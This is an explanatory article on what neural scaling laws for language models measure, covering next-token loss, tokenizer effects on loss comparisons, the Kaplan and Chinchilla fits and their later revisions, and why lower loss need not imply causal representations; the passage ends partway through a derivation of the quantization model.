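# What neural scaling laws measure for language models, and why lower predictive loss need not mean better causal representations

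## What does a language model's loss measure?

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Current models are neural networks with billions of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training on a very large body of writing. The prediction error of these networks, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, training text and computing power. Neural scaling laws are the equations that researchers fit to such curves.

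A falling loss shows that a language model is getting better at predicting text. Text describes a world in which some things cause others, so a model might improve its predictions by representing those causes better. It might also improve them by learning more about spelling, formatting and the habits of writers. It is hard to tell from the loss alone which of these happened, because the loss is calculated only from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens that appear in the text.

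### Tokens and next-token prediction

Before a language model receives any text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes as a loop. The method starts with single characters or bytes (a byte is the unit in which computers store text, and a plain Latin letter takes one). It merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a corpus into a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and averages about 4.57 bytes of English per token.

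The first stage of training, pretraining, consists of predicting the next token over and over. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every other token in the text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

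loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln q(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and q is the probability the model gave to token tᵢ after the tokens before it. This average is the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it probability 1, 0.693 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.605 if it was 0.01. The amount grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The loss is measured in nats here. With base-2 logarithms it would be in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.303 nats has a perplexity of 10, so on average it is as uncertain as if ten tokens were equally likely.

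The loss can also be read as a file size. A token's surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, is the number of bits that an ideal code built on the model's predictions needs to store that token. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) notes that arithmetic coding, a standard technique, comes within a couple of bits of this ideal on long sequences. Cross-entropy is average surprisal, so training a network to predict the next token also trains it as a text compressor. This is why *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats "compressor" and "predictor" as equivalent.

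As Greene shows, the analogy with compression is limited because the short file is useful only to someone who already has the model. On a one-megabyte sample of news, the smallest model Greene tested needs 0.80 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.03 for the common compression program gzip. If the model's own 600 megabytes are counted as part of the file, the figure rises to about 4,800. The loss measures how good the predictions are, regardless of how large or convoluted the model is.

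After pretraining, companies train models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems and for behaving as useful assistants. The pretraining loss also does not depend on this later stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

### Entropy and divergence

Even a perfect predictor has a loss above zero, because people who write "I really like" do not all follow it with the same word. A model's loss therefore has two parts, one from this variation in the text and one from the model's errors in predicting it. A source with only two tokens can illustrate both.

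Let the source emit A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, each time regardless of what came before. A model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. Seven times in ten A comes up and the penalty is −ln 0.6 = 0.5108; three times in ten B comes up and the penalty is −ln 0.4 = 0.9163. So:

loss = 0.7 × 0.5108 + 0.3 × 0.9163 = 0.6325 nats

A model with exactly the source's own probabilities would still have a loss of:

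entropy = 0.7 × 0.3567 + 0.3 × 1.2040 = 0.6109 nats

This second figure is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that belongs to the source itself. The remaining 0.0216 nats are the model's fault. The split holds for any source p and any model q, and it takes one line of algebra, adding and subtracting Σ p ln p:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The left side is the loss, and the right side is the entropy of the source plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source. This divergence is the excess loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the source's, so in expectation only the true distribution gets the best score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) relies on this property in its analysis of language-model metrics.

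Here are four models of the same source:

| Probability given to A | Probability given to B | Loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.6109 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.6325 | 0.0216 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.6931 | 0.0823 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.3886 | 0.7777 |

The model in the last row gives A the highest probability, as the perfect model does, so if it had to name one token each time, it would be right just as often. Its loss is still more than twice as high because it gives A far too much probability. Unlike a count of correct guesses, loss depends on the whole set of probabilities.

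Small differences in loss per token can add up to large differences in the probability that two models assign to a long text. An excess of 0.0216 nats per token adds up to 21.6 nats on average over 1,000 tokens. At that gap, the true source makes the sequence about 2.4 billion times more probable than the model does.

In real text the probabilities depend on the context, and the identity applies to each context separately. The overall loss is the average of entropy plus divergence over the contexts the source produces, weighted by how often each occurs. A context that never occurs does not affect the loss, however poor the model's predictions would be there.

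Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so we can directly measure only the total loss, not its two parts. A loss of 0.6325 could come from the flawed model above or from a perfect model of a slightly more random source, one with probabilities of about 0.672 and 0.328. The fitted constant in a scaling law, called the irreducible loss, is an attempt to estimate the entropy part from how the loss changes with scale.

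### Why two losses are hard to compare

Loss per token depends on what counts as a token. *Ask a Local* (2025) gives the case of a tokenizer that keeps "Word" whole and another that cuts it into "Wo" and "rd". Once "Wo" is there, "rd" is easy to guess, so the average over the two pieces comes out lower. With made-up probabilities for two models that find the word exactly equally likely:

| | "Word" | "Wo" + "rd" |
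|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.01 | 0.02, then 0.5 |
| Total loss (nats) | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| Loss per token (nats) | 4.605 | 2.303 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 10 |
| Bits per byte | 1.66 | 1.66 |

The predictions are the same and the perplexities differ by a factor of ten. The last row is the usual remedy, which is to divide the total by the number of bytes. That number belongs to the text and stays fixed however a tokenizer cuts it:

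bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2)

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) chose bits per byte for the benchmark in *The Pile*, a large collection of English text for training and testing language models. The collection averages 0.29335 tokens per byte with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, so a loss of 3 nats per GPT-2 token is about 1.27 bits per byte.

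The correction matters in practice, though perplexity figures can exaggerate it. *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) tests a new rule for merging symbols against ordinary byte-pair encoding. It reports that the new rule lowered perplexity on validation text by 13 percent, from 312.78 to 271.47, but lowered bits per character (the same idea with characters in place of bytes) by only 1 percent. Most of that gap arises because perplexity is an exponential of the loss per token, which fell by about 2.5 percent. The rest arises because the new rule cuts the text into slightly more tokens.

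The effect can be larger between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, observes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a comparison that ignores this makes Anthropic's models look better than they are. Comparisons within one company can have the same flaw. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the company's published curve may not correct for the change.

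Bits per byte removes the arbitrary choice of denominator, but it still depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo show this with models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. On English web text, these models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens and worse with smaller or larger ones. Their scores differ because byte-pair encoding builds its vocabulary from data and turns common strings into single tokens. The tokenizer therefore already contains some of the statistics of English, and even a uniform guess over the vocabulary favours common text. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that, for tokenizers that differ in this way, no metric can have three desirable properties at once: reserving the best score for the true distribution, giving equal scores to equal predictions, and giving all untrained models the same score. Bits per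 byte lacks the third, which seems the right one to give up when the question is how well a tokenizer and a model together predict a text.

Loss is also hard to compare across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes, while a Latin one takes one. Dividing the loss by bytes therefore makes Khmer look easier to predict than it is. Dividing by characters makes Chinese look harder to predict than it is, because each Chinese character carries more information than an English one, and Chinese nearly always has a higher loss per character as a result.

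Losses on different texts are not comparable in any unit, because the entropy part of the loss differs between texts. Greene measured one model, Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three texts. Its loss was 0.60 bits per byte on news articles from 2026, 0.56 on a papal encyclical of the same year and 1.87 on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a largely invented language. For this reason, Gao and colleagues warn against ranking a model's skill in different fields by its raw perplexity in each. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's published loss values come from a fixed sample of its own code. Anthropic's values come from its own data and are in its own units, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's caution that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. A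 difference in loss is informative about two models when both are tested on the same unseen text and their losses are in the same unit.

### Representations, interventions and two senses of "causal"

A network turns input text into output probabilities by computing layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations that encode an input are the network's representation of that input, though some researchers reserve the word "representation" for activations after a change of coordinates that makes their structure easier to see. The data-generating process is whatever produced the training data, which for text is people writing about the world. The distribution p in the identity above describes how often that process produces each text, but not how the process works.

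The difference appears when someone interferes with the process. Suppose that air pressure is low on 30 percent of days, that storms come on 80 percent of those days and 10 percent of the others, and that a barometer reads low exactly when the pressure is low. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. If they instead push the needle down by hand, they should expect a storm with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, the rate over all days, because the needle has no effect on the weather.

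Pushing the needle is an intervention, because it sets the variable from outside instead of observing its value. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the probability of a storm after observing a low reading is P(storm | low), and the probability after forcing one is P(storm | do(low)). A long record of readings and storms, kept by someone who never touches the needle, shows that the first is 0.8 but contains no interventions from which to measure the second, 0.31. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, state that the two coincide for an agent's actions if the actions in the data were random or, more generally, if no unmeasured factor influenced both action and outcome. Otherwise the observed probability is only a prediction. The paper also separates three things often conflated under the phrase "world model". A predictor gives what is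 likely to come next, a representation turns raw observations into usable variables, and a causal model contains the mechanisms that determine what an intervention would do; the loss measures how well a model does the first of these.

The word "causal" has two uses in this literature. In interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside, it often describes the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classes the claim that an internal feature controls a capability as a claim about causal influence within the model. Researchers test it by overwriting activations and watching the output. In causal representation learning, the causal variables are those that produced the data, and the aim is to recover them from observations. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses Pearl's terms to express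 the standard for this second sense, which is that the model's variables must support stable predictions under intervention, not just capture correlations in passive data.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose a network trained on the barometer diary has an activation that tracks the needle. If a researcher switches that activation from "high" to "low" and the predicted chance of a storm jumps, the activation affects the output, but the needle still does not cause storms. Another network might have an activation that matches air pressure, the real cause, but that no later layer uses, so overwriting it would not change the output. From here on, "causal representation" means internal variables that match the causes in the process that produced the data and so support predictions about interventions on that process. Experiments that edit activations are relevant here as evidence about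 such variables.

The formula for the loss uses only the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so models with different internal activations can have the same loss. For example, if we apply an invertible linear map to one layer's activations and fold the inverse into the weights that multiply them, every activation in that layer can change while the output probabilities and the loss stay the same. A lower loss on the same text is evidence that a model's output probabilities are closer to those of the text's source.

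## What do the scaling laws state, and how are they fitted?

Scaling laws for language models relate next-token loss to the size of a model and the resources used to train it. They are power laws, usually with a constant added. In a power law y = k/x^α, doubling x always divides y by 2^α, however large x is. Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and extrapolate it to predict the loss of a much larger one.

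Most papers write N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens, and C for the training compute, counted in single additions and multiplications (FLOPs). For transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, C is roughly 6ND. Per parameter, predicting a token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

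### Separate laws for parameters, data and compute

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2, a dataset of about 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on the forum Reddit. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. These counts exclude the embeddings, the parameters that turn each token into a list of numbers, because the trend in loss with model size looked cleaner without them.

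They measured each factor while the others were plentiful. For model size, they trained networks of many sizes on the whole collection until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained a 36-layer network on subsets of the collection and stopped each run when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. For compute, they looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss on each budget. The fitted curves, with C in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each), are:

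L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The large constants depend on the tokenizer and, as Kaplan and colleagues note, have no fundamental meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls:

| Factor increased | Exponent | Fall in loss after doubling | Fall in loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 16.1% |
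| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 10.9% |

At these rates, halving the loss by adding parameters alone would require a model about 9,000 times larger. The regularity of the trends impressed readers, since some held over more than six orders of magnitude.

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size for a given amount of training compute, C, grows as C^0.73, while the number of training tokens grows only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, developers should therefore train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and by early 2022 the largest models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, though most had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

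### One formula for parameters and data

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted all the final losses with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Its three terms come from comparing three predictors. A perfect predictor has a loss equal to the entropy of the text, which is E. The best possible transformer with N parameters does worse, because no setting of its parameters reproduces the true probabilities, and A/N^α is that gap. The trained transformer does worse still, because it has made one pass through a finite sample, and B/D^β is that further gap. Splitting the loss this way is exact, since it only adds and subtracts the same quantities. The formula assumes that each gap shrinks as a power law and that the second depends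 only on D. If E is the entropy, the other two terms add up to the excess loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants by minimising the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses. They scored each difference with the Huber function, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that a few failed runs would not dominate the fit. Because this kind of search can get stuck in a poor solution, they started it from 4,500 combinations of values and kept the best result: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

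They then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the formula gives:

406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083

410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163

loss = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

The table compares this with larger models, more data, and Gopher, an earlier model from the same laboratory that used about as much compute as Chinchilla. The terms are rounded.

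| Parameters | Tokens | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.859 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |

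Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the predicted loss by 0.045 nats, which is 2 percent of the total but 18 percent of the part above E. How large an improvement seems therefore depends heavily on the value of E. In the table, Chinchilla also has a lower predicted loss than Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters. When Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on parts of The Pile, Chinchilla had fewer bits per byte on all of them, though they caution that it may have seen more of the test text because it was trained on four times as much text.

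### Why the two papers disagreed

With C fixed, the product of N and D is fixed too, so one percent more parameters means about one percent fewer tokens. The loss is lowest where a small trade between the two no longer changes it, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N gives a best model size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.46 with the fitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the exponent in two ways without the formula. They got 0.50 by taking the lowest loss at each level of compute from their training curves, and 0.49 by training models of different sizes on nine fixed compute budgets and finding the size with the lowest loss for each. All three estimates are far below Kaplan's 0.73 and mean that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate.

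Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, which penalised short ones. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's procedure and then corrected it one step at a time. On RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, the exponent for model size moved as follows:

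| Training setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure, reproduced | 0.835 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.706 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each size, no decay | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for about a tenth of the compute in the larger models of this study and about nine tenths in the smallest, so leaving it out greatly understated the compute used by small models. Warmup, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero, lasted so long in Kaplan's setup that small models reached their optimal compute budget before it ended. The learning-rate schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed made little difference, and the final row matches their exponent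 even though the learning rate in those runs never decays.

Porian started from Kaplan's uncorrected exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the number of tokens processed between weight updates. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explain the corrected figure by the way Kaplan counted parameters. They generated artificial losses from Hoffmann's formula for models in Kaplan's size range, fitted them without counting embeddings, and got an exponent close to 0.73. By their relation between the two counts, a network with 10 million other parameters has about 10 million in its embeddings, so leaving out embeddings changes the count a great deal for small models and hardly at all for large ones.

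*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) found the same effect in real networks with only two layers. Parameters and data grew at nearly equal rates when embeddings were counted, and the exponent for parameters was 0.74 when they were not. Neither study needed a change of schedule. The 0.73 was therefore largely a product of counting rules and poorly tuned small models, and a fitted exponent is hard to interpret without knowing how parameters were counted and how well the models were tuned.

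### The 2024 refit

Two years after Chinchilla, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit of the five constants. They did not have the original losses, so they recovered 245 of them from the position and colour of the points in a published figure, to an accuracy of about 0.01 nats. They dropped five outliers with very little data per parameter and ran the same fitting procedure:

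| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The shifts in E and β are much too large to be due to chance. They were mainly caused by a mistake in the original code, which one of the original authors confirmed. The code averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so the search stopped before reaching the best values. The same mistake made the confidence intervals implausibly narrow. Besiroglu estimates that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding also made the published constants less accurate. Writing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 raises the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. With the unrounded values,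 the loss calculated above for Chinchilla would be 1.92 instead of 1.94.

The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97 nats, and 1.93 nats with ten times the parameters. These totals are within 0.04 nats of the earlier ones, but Chinchilla's estimated excess loss drops from 0.25 to 0.16 nats. Correcting the curve fitting alone thus removed more than a third of the estimated gap between Chinchilla and perfect prediction.

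The refit also resolved an inconsistency between the original constants, which imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, and the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used. With the new constants, αA/N^α and βB/D^β are both 0.028 for Chinchilla, so the model is almost exactly at the predicted optimum. The estimate is less precise for larger budgets. At 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit.

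### What E means

E is the loss that the formula gives when N and D are both infinite. Hoffmann and colleagues write that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". No one has trained a model near that limit, so the value of E comes from how the curve bends over the range of the experiments.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the trend and used no constant, which amounts to setting E to zero. They knew that the loss must eventually level off, because language has nonzero entropy. Their laws also contradict each other at large scale, since the law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than the law for data allows. The two curves cross at roughly a trillion parameters and 1.7 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues suggested, with much uncertainty, that this loss might be a rough estimate of the entropy. Hoffmann's 1.69 is close but doesn't confirm it, because the two figures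 come from different text and different tokenizers, and the refit has since changed Hoffmann's estimate.

Including the constant E in a fit also changes the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six models from Pythia, a family trained on The Pile, with and without E. Leaving it out nearly halved the exponent and raised the mean squared error almost tenfold. This difference in fitting explains much of the gap between Kaplan's 0.076 and Hoffmann's 0.34, since Kaplan's exponent describes the whole loss and Hoffmann's describes only the part that depends on model size. With unlimited data, the whole loss in Hoffmann's formula falls roughly as N^−0.107 near 100 million parameters and N^−0.059 near one billion, and Kaplan's exponent lies between the two. If the loss has a floor, it should curve on a logarithmic plot, so a straight line describes it only over a limited range.

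The value of E also depends on the shape of the formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted Hoffmann's formula and their own to the same losses. E was 0.45 with Hoffmann's formula and 0.03 with theirs on one set of runs, and 1.75 and 1.14 on another. They do not take the value of 0.03 to mean that the text is almost perfectly predictable. Their formula contains a term that falls more slowly at large scale, and this term can account for loss that would otherwise be attributed to the constant E. None of their models was large enough for the loss to level off, and a slowly falling term and a constant are hard to tell apart over the observed range.

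The fitted value of E also depends on the data and architecture. Barkeshli and colleagues got an E of 2.80 by fitting Hoffmann's formula to two-layer networks with at most 100 tokens of context. Such a network cannot use earlier text in a document, so its loss should level off above the entropy of the text however wide it becomes. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026), which compares two designs for models that take images as well as text, notes that reading E as entropy assumes that an architecture can remove all of its own error as it grows. If it cannot, the remaining error becomes part of E.

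Barkeshli and colleagues go further and argue that natural language has no intrinsic entropy, because no true generative model defines its probabilities. One can answer that a dataset collected in a fixed way has a distribution, even if nobody can write it down. E would then depend on the dataset, so English would have no single value of E.

A measured loss on unseen text sets an upper limit on the entropy, but nothing comparable sets a lower limit. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) sensibly treats the irreducible loss as an assumption to vary. Its working value, extrapolated from public models, is 0.593 bits per byte. Its upper value is 0.638, the lowest loss among its reference models, achieved by Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That model has 0.044 bits per byte of excess loss under the working value and none under the upper value.

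### What newer fits have revised

Hoffmann's formula adds a term for parameters to a term for data, so extra text is worth the same to a small model as to a large one. Videau and colleagues checked this by estimating the slopes of the loss surface directly from two grids of runs, with 404 and 134 combinations of size and data. They found that extra data helps larger models more. Their formula allows for this with one additional exponent:

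L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, the new formula is the same as Hoffmann's. On their main grids, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. On the smaller grid, the new formula cut the average error in predicting three much larger runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On the larger grid, it cut the error for the runs furthest from the fitted data only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, but it clearly improved predictions nearer the data. On the original Chinchilla losses, k was close to 1 and the two formulas did about equally well. The interaction therefore seems to be real and to vary in strength with the dataset and training recipe.

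Barkeshli and colleagues recommend dropping the formula. They split the recovered Chinchilla losses into training and test portions 20 times and compared the formula with two general-purpose regression methods, which had nearly half the error on the test portions. They also fitted a separate curve in D for each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, whereas the formula has a single β. These separate curves fit far better, but the paper acknowledges that they have many more constants. The recommendation for allocating compute barely changed, with a model-size exponent of 0.48 under their method and 0.51 under Hoffmann's formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) likewise cites *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) for the finding that the best ratio of data to parameters is fairly robust to problems in the original analysis.

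Forecasts of the loss are much less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei ran the standard fitting procedure on four sets of real training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. They searched for other constants that matched the observed losses at least as well, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these curves by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Better optimisation would narrow this range, since the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the minimum, but it would not eliminate it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1 percent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

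If every model in a series is trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the parameter count N and the token count D always grow together, and the fit cannot separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted formulas to runs with a single ratio and tested them on runs with other ratios. On average, Hoffmann's formula explained 78 percent of the variation in loss in the test runs, and Kaplan's joint formula for parameters and data explained 50 percent.

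### What the laws hold fixed

The loss L(N, D) depends on more than N and D. Porian and colleagues point out that many different models have N parameters and there are many ways to train them on D tokens. Ideally the formula would describe the best of these, but in practice each study picks one architecture, one data mixture and one training recipe, and its constants apply to that combination.

Some changes to the architecture barely affect the loss. When Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. Replacing the transformer has a larger effect. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but predicted later ones less accurately.

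Changes to the training recipe can lower the whole curve or alter its slope. In Porian's experiments, lowering the learning rate during a run reduced the loss at every scale. Shorter warmup and better tuning helped small models a lot but large ones very little, which made the curve flatter. Barkeshli and colleagues report preliminary signs that a different change can make the curve steeper. They used maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network. The exponent for model size was about 0.5, compared with 0.35 under the usual scheme. That comparison is weak because the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size, and all the networks were small.

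Changing the data affects the fitted constants more than the recommended split of compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on C4, a collection of web text, and on GitHub code, and found that the best model size grew with compute with exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. They expected this to hold only while models see each text no more than once. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by DeepSeek in which better data shifted the best split towards larger models. When Kaplan and colleagues kept the training data fixed but tested on books or Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a nearly constant amount and fell with model size at almost the same rate.

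In Hoffmann's formula, L is the loss, N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the losses. Compute enters through the product of N and D. The formula has no term for activations, features or anything else about how a network encodes its input. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to most of the details of its molecules.

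Networks with similar losses can differ considerably inside. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that a transformer with 6 layers, each 4,288 numbers wide, came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers, each 1,600 wide. The scaling law predicts nearly the same loss for both, although the first has only 6 successive stages in which to build up its representation of a text and the second has 48.

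## Why does loss fall as a power law, and must a model learn the data's structure for that?

Most explanations of why the scaling laws hold are claims about what a network learns. Each is based on something a limited model leaves unlearned, such as the fine detail of a smooth function, rare skills, or the influence of distant words, and on how fast that remainder shrinks as the model or the dataset grows. Several of these mechanisms can produce a power law, so the shape of the loss curve does not show what a model has learned. In some of them, the model learns no representation at all.

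### Approximating a smooth function

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start with a smooth function of d variables. Cut the space of inputs into cubes with sides of length h, and let the model use one constant value in each. Filling the space takes N = h^−d cubes. Within a cube the function varies by an amount proportional to h, so the squared error is proportional to h², or N^(−2/d). Many neural networks do better because they compute functions made of flat, tilted pieces. The error within each piece then shrinks as h² and the squared error as h⁴:

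excess loss ∝ h⁴ = N^(−4/d)

Excess next-token loss follows the same rule, because the divergence between two nearby distributions grows with the square of the difference between them.

Sharma and Kaplan assume that a network maps its raw inputs onto a surface of much lower dimension d, the data manifold, which keeps only the features that matter for its predictions. Halving h takes 2^d times as many parameters, so a high-dimensional manifold gives slow improvement over many orders of magnitude.

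They tested this by measuring the exponent α and the dimension d separately. They trained student networks to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 input features, and estimated d from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors in the students' last hidden layer. In these networks, d was almost exactly 4/α. For GPT-type language models, 4/α was about 53 while d was at least 90. The theory allows this, since a function with a simple structure can be easier to approximate than a generic one, which makes 4/d a lower limit for α. But the true gap is probably wider, because the 53 comes from Kaplan's exponent for the whole loss, and the theory covers only the excess above the irreducible loss. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348, 4/α is about 11.5.

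Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the argument to data. The distance from a new point on the manifold to the nearest of D training points shrinks as D^(−1/d), and the loss depends on a power of that distance. Their teacher–student experiments fit this well, but the link between exponent and dimension was less clear for image classifiers on standard datasets. Barkeshli and colleagues object that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold, which puts the theory's basic assumption in doubt for language. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also says it is unclear how such theories apply to language models. Even where the theory holds, d counts the directions that a network uses for prediction, regardless of what those directions represent.

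### Learning skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) treat prediction as many separate skills, which they call quanta. A skill can be knowing a fact, carrying out an algorithm or any other ability that lowers the loss. They assume that a model either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that the frequencies with which skills are needed to predict text follow a power law.

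Rank the skills from most to least common, and let p(k) be the fraction of tokens that call for skill k:

p(k) = k^−(1+a) / Z

Here a is a positive number and Z is the sum of k^−(1+a) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. Suppose that each token calls for exactly one skill, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from u to v. A model with the n most common skills then has an average loss of:

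L(n) = v × Σ(k ≤ n) p(k) + u × Σ(k > n) p(k) = v + (u − v) × Σ(k > n) p(k)

The last step uses the fact that the two sums add up to 1. What remains above v is proportional to the total frequency of the missing skills. Because k^−(1+a) falls steadily, that sum is close to the area under the corresponding curve:

Σ(k > n) k^−(1+a) ≈ ∫ₙ^∞ x^−(1+a) dx = n^−a / a

Therefore:

L(n) − v ≈ (u − v) × n^−a / (aZ)

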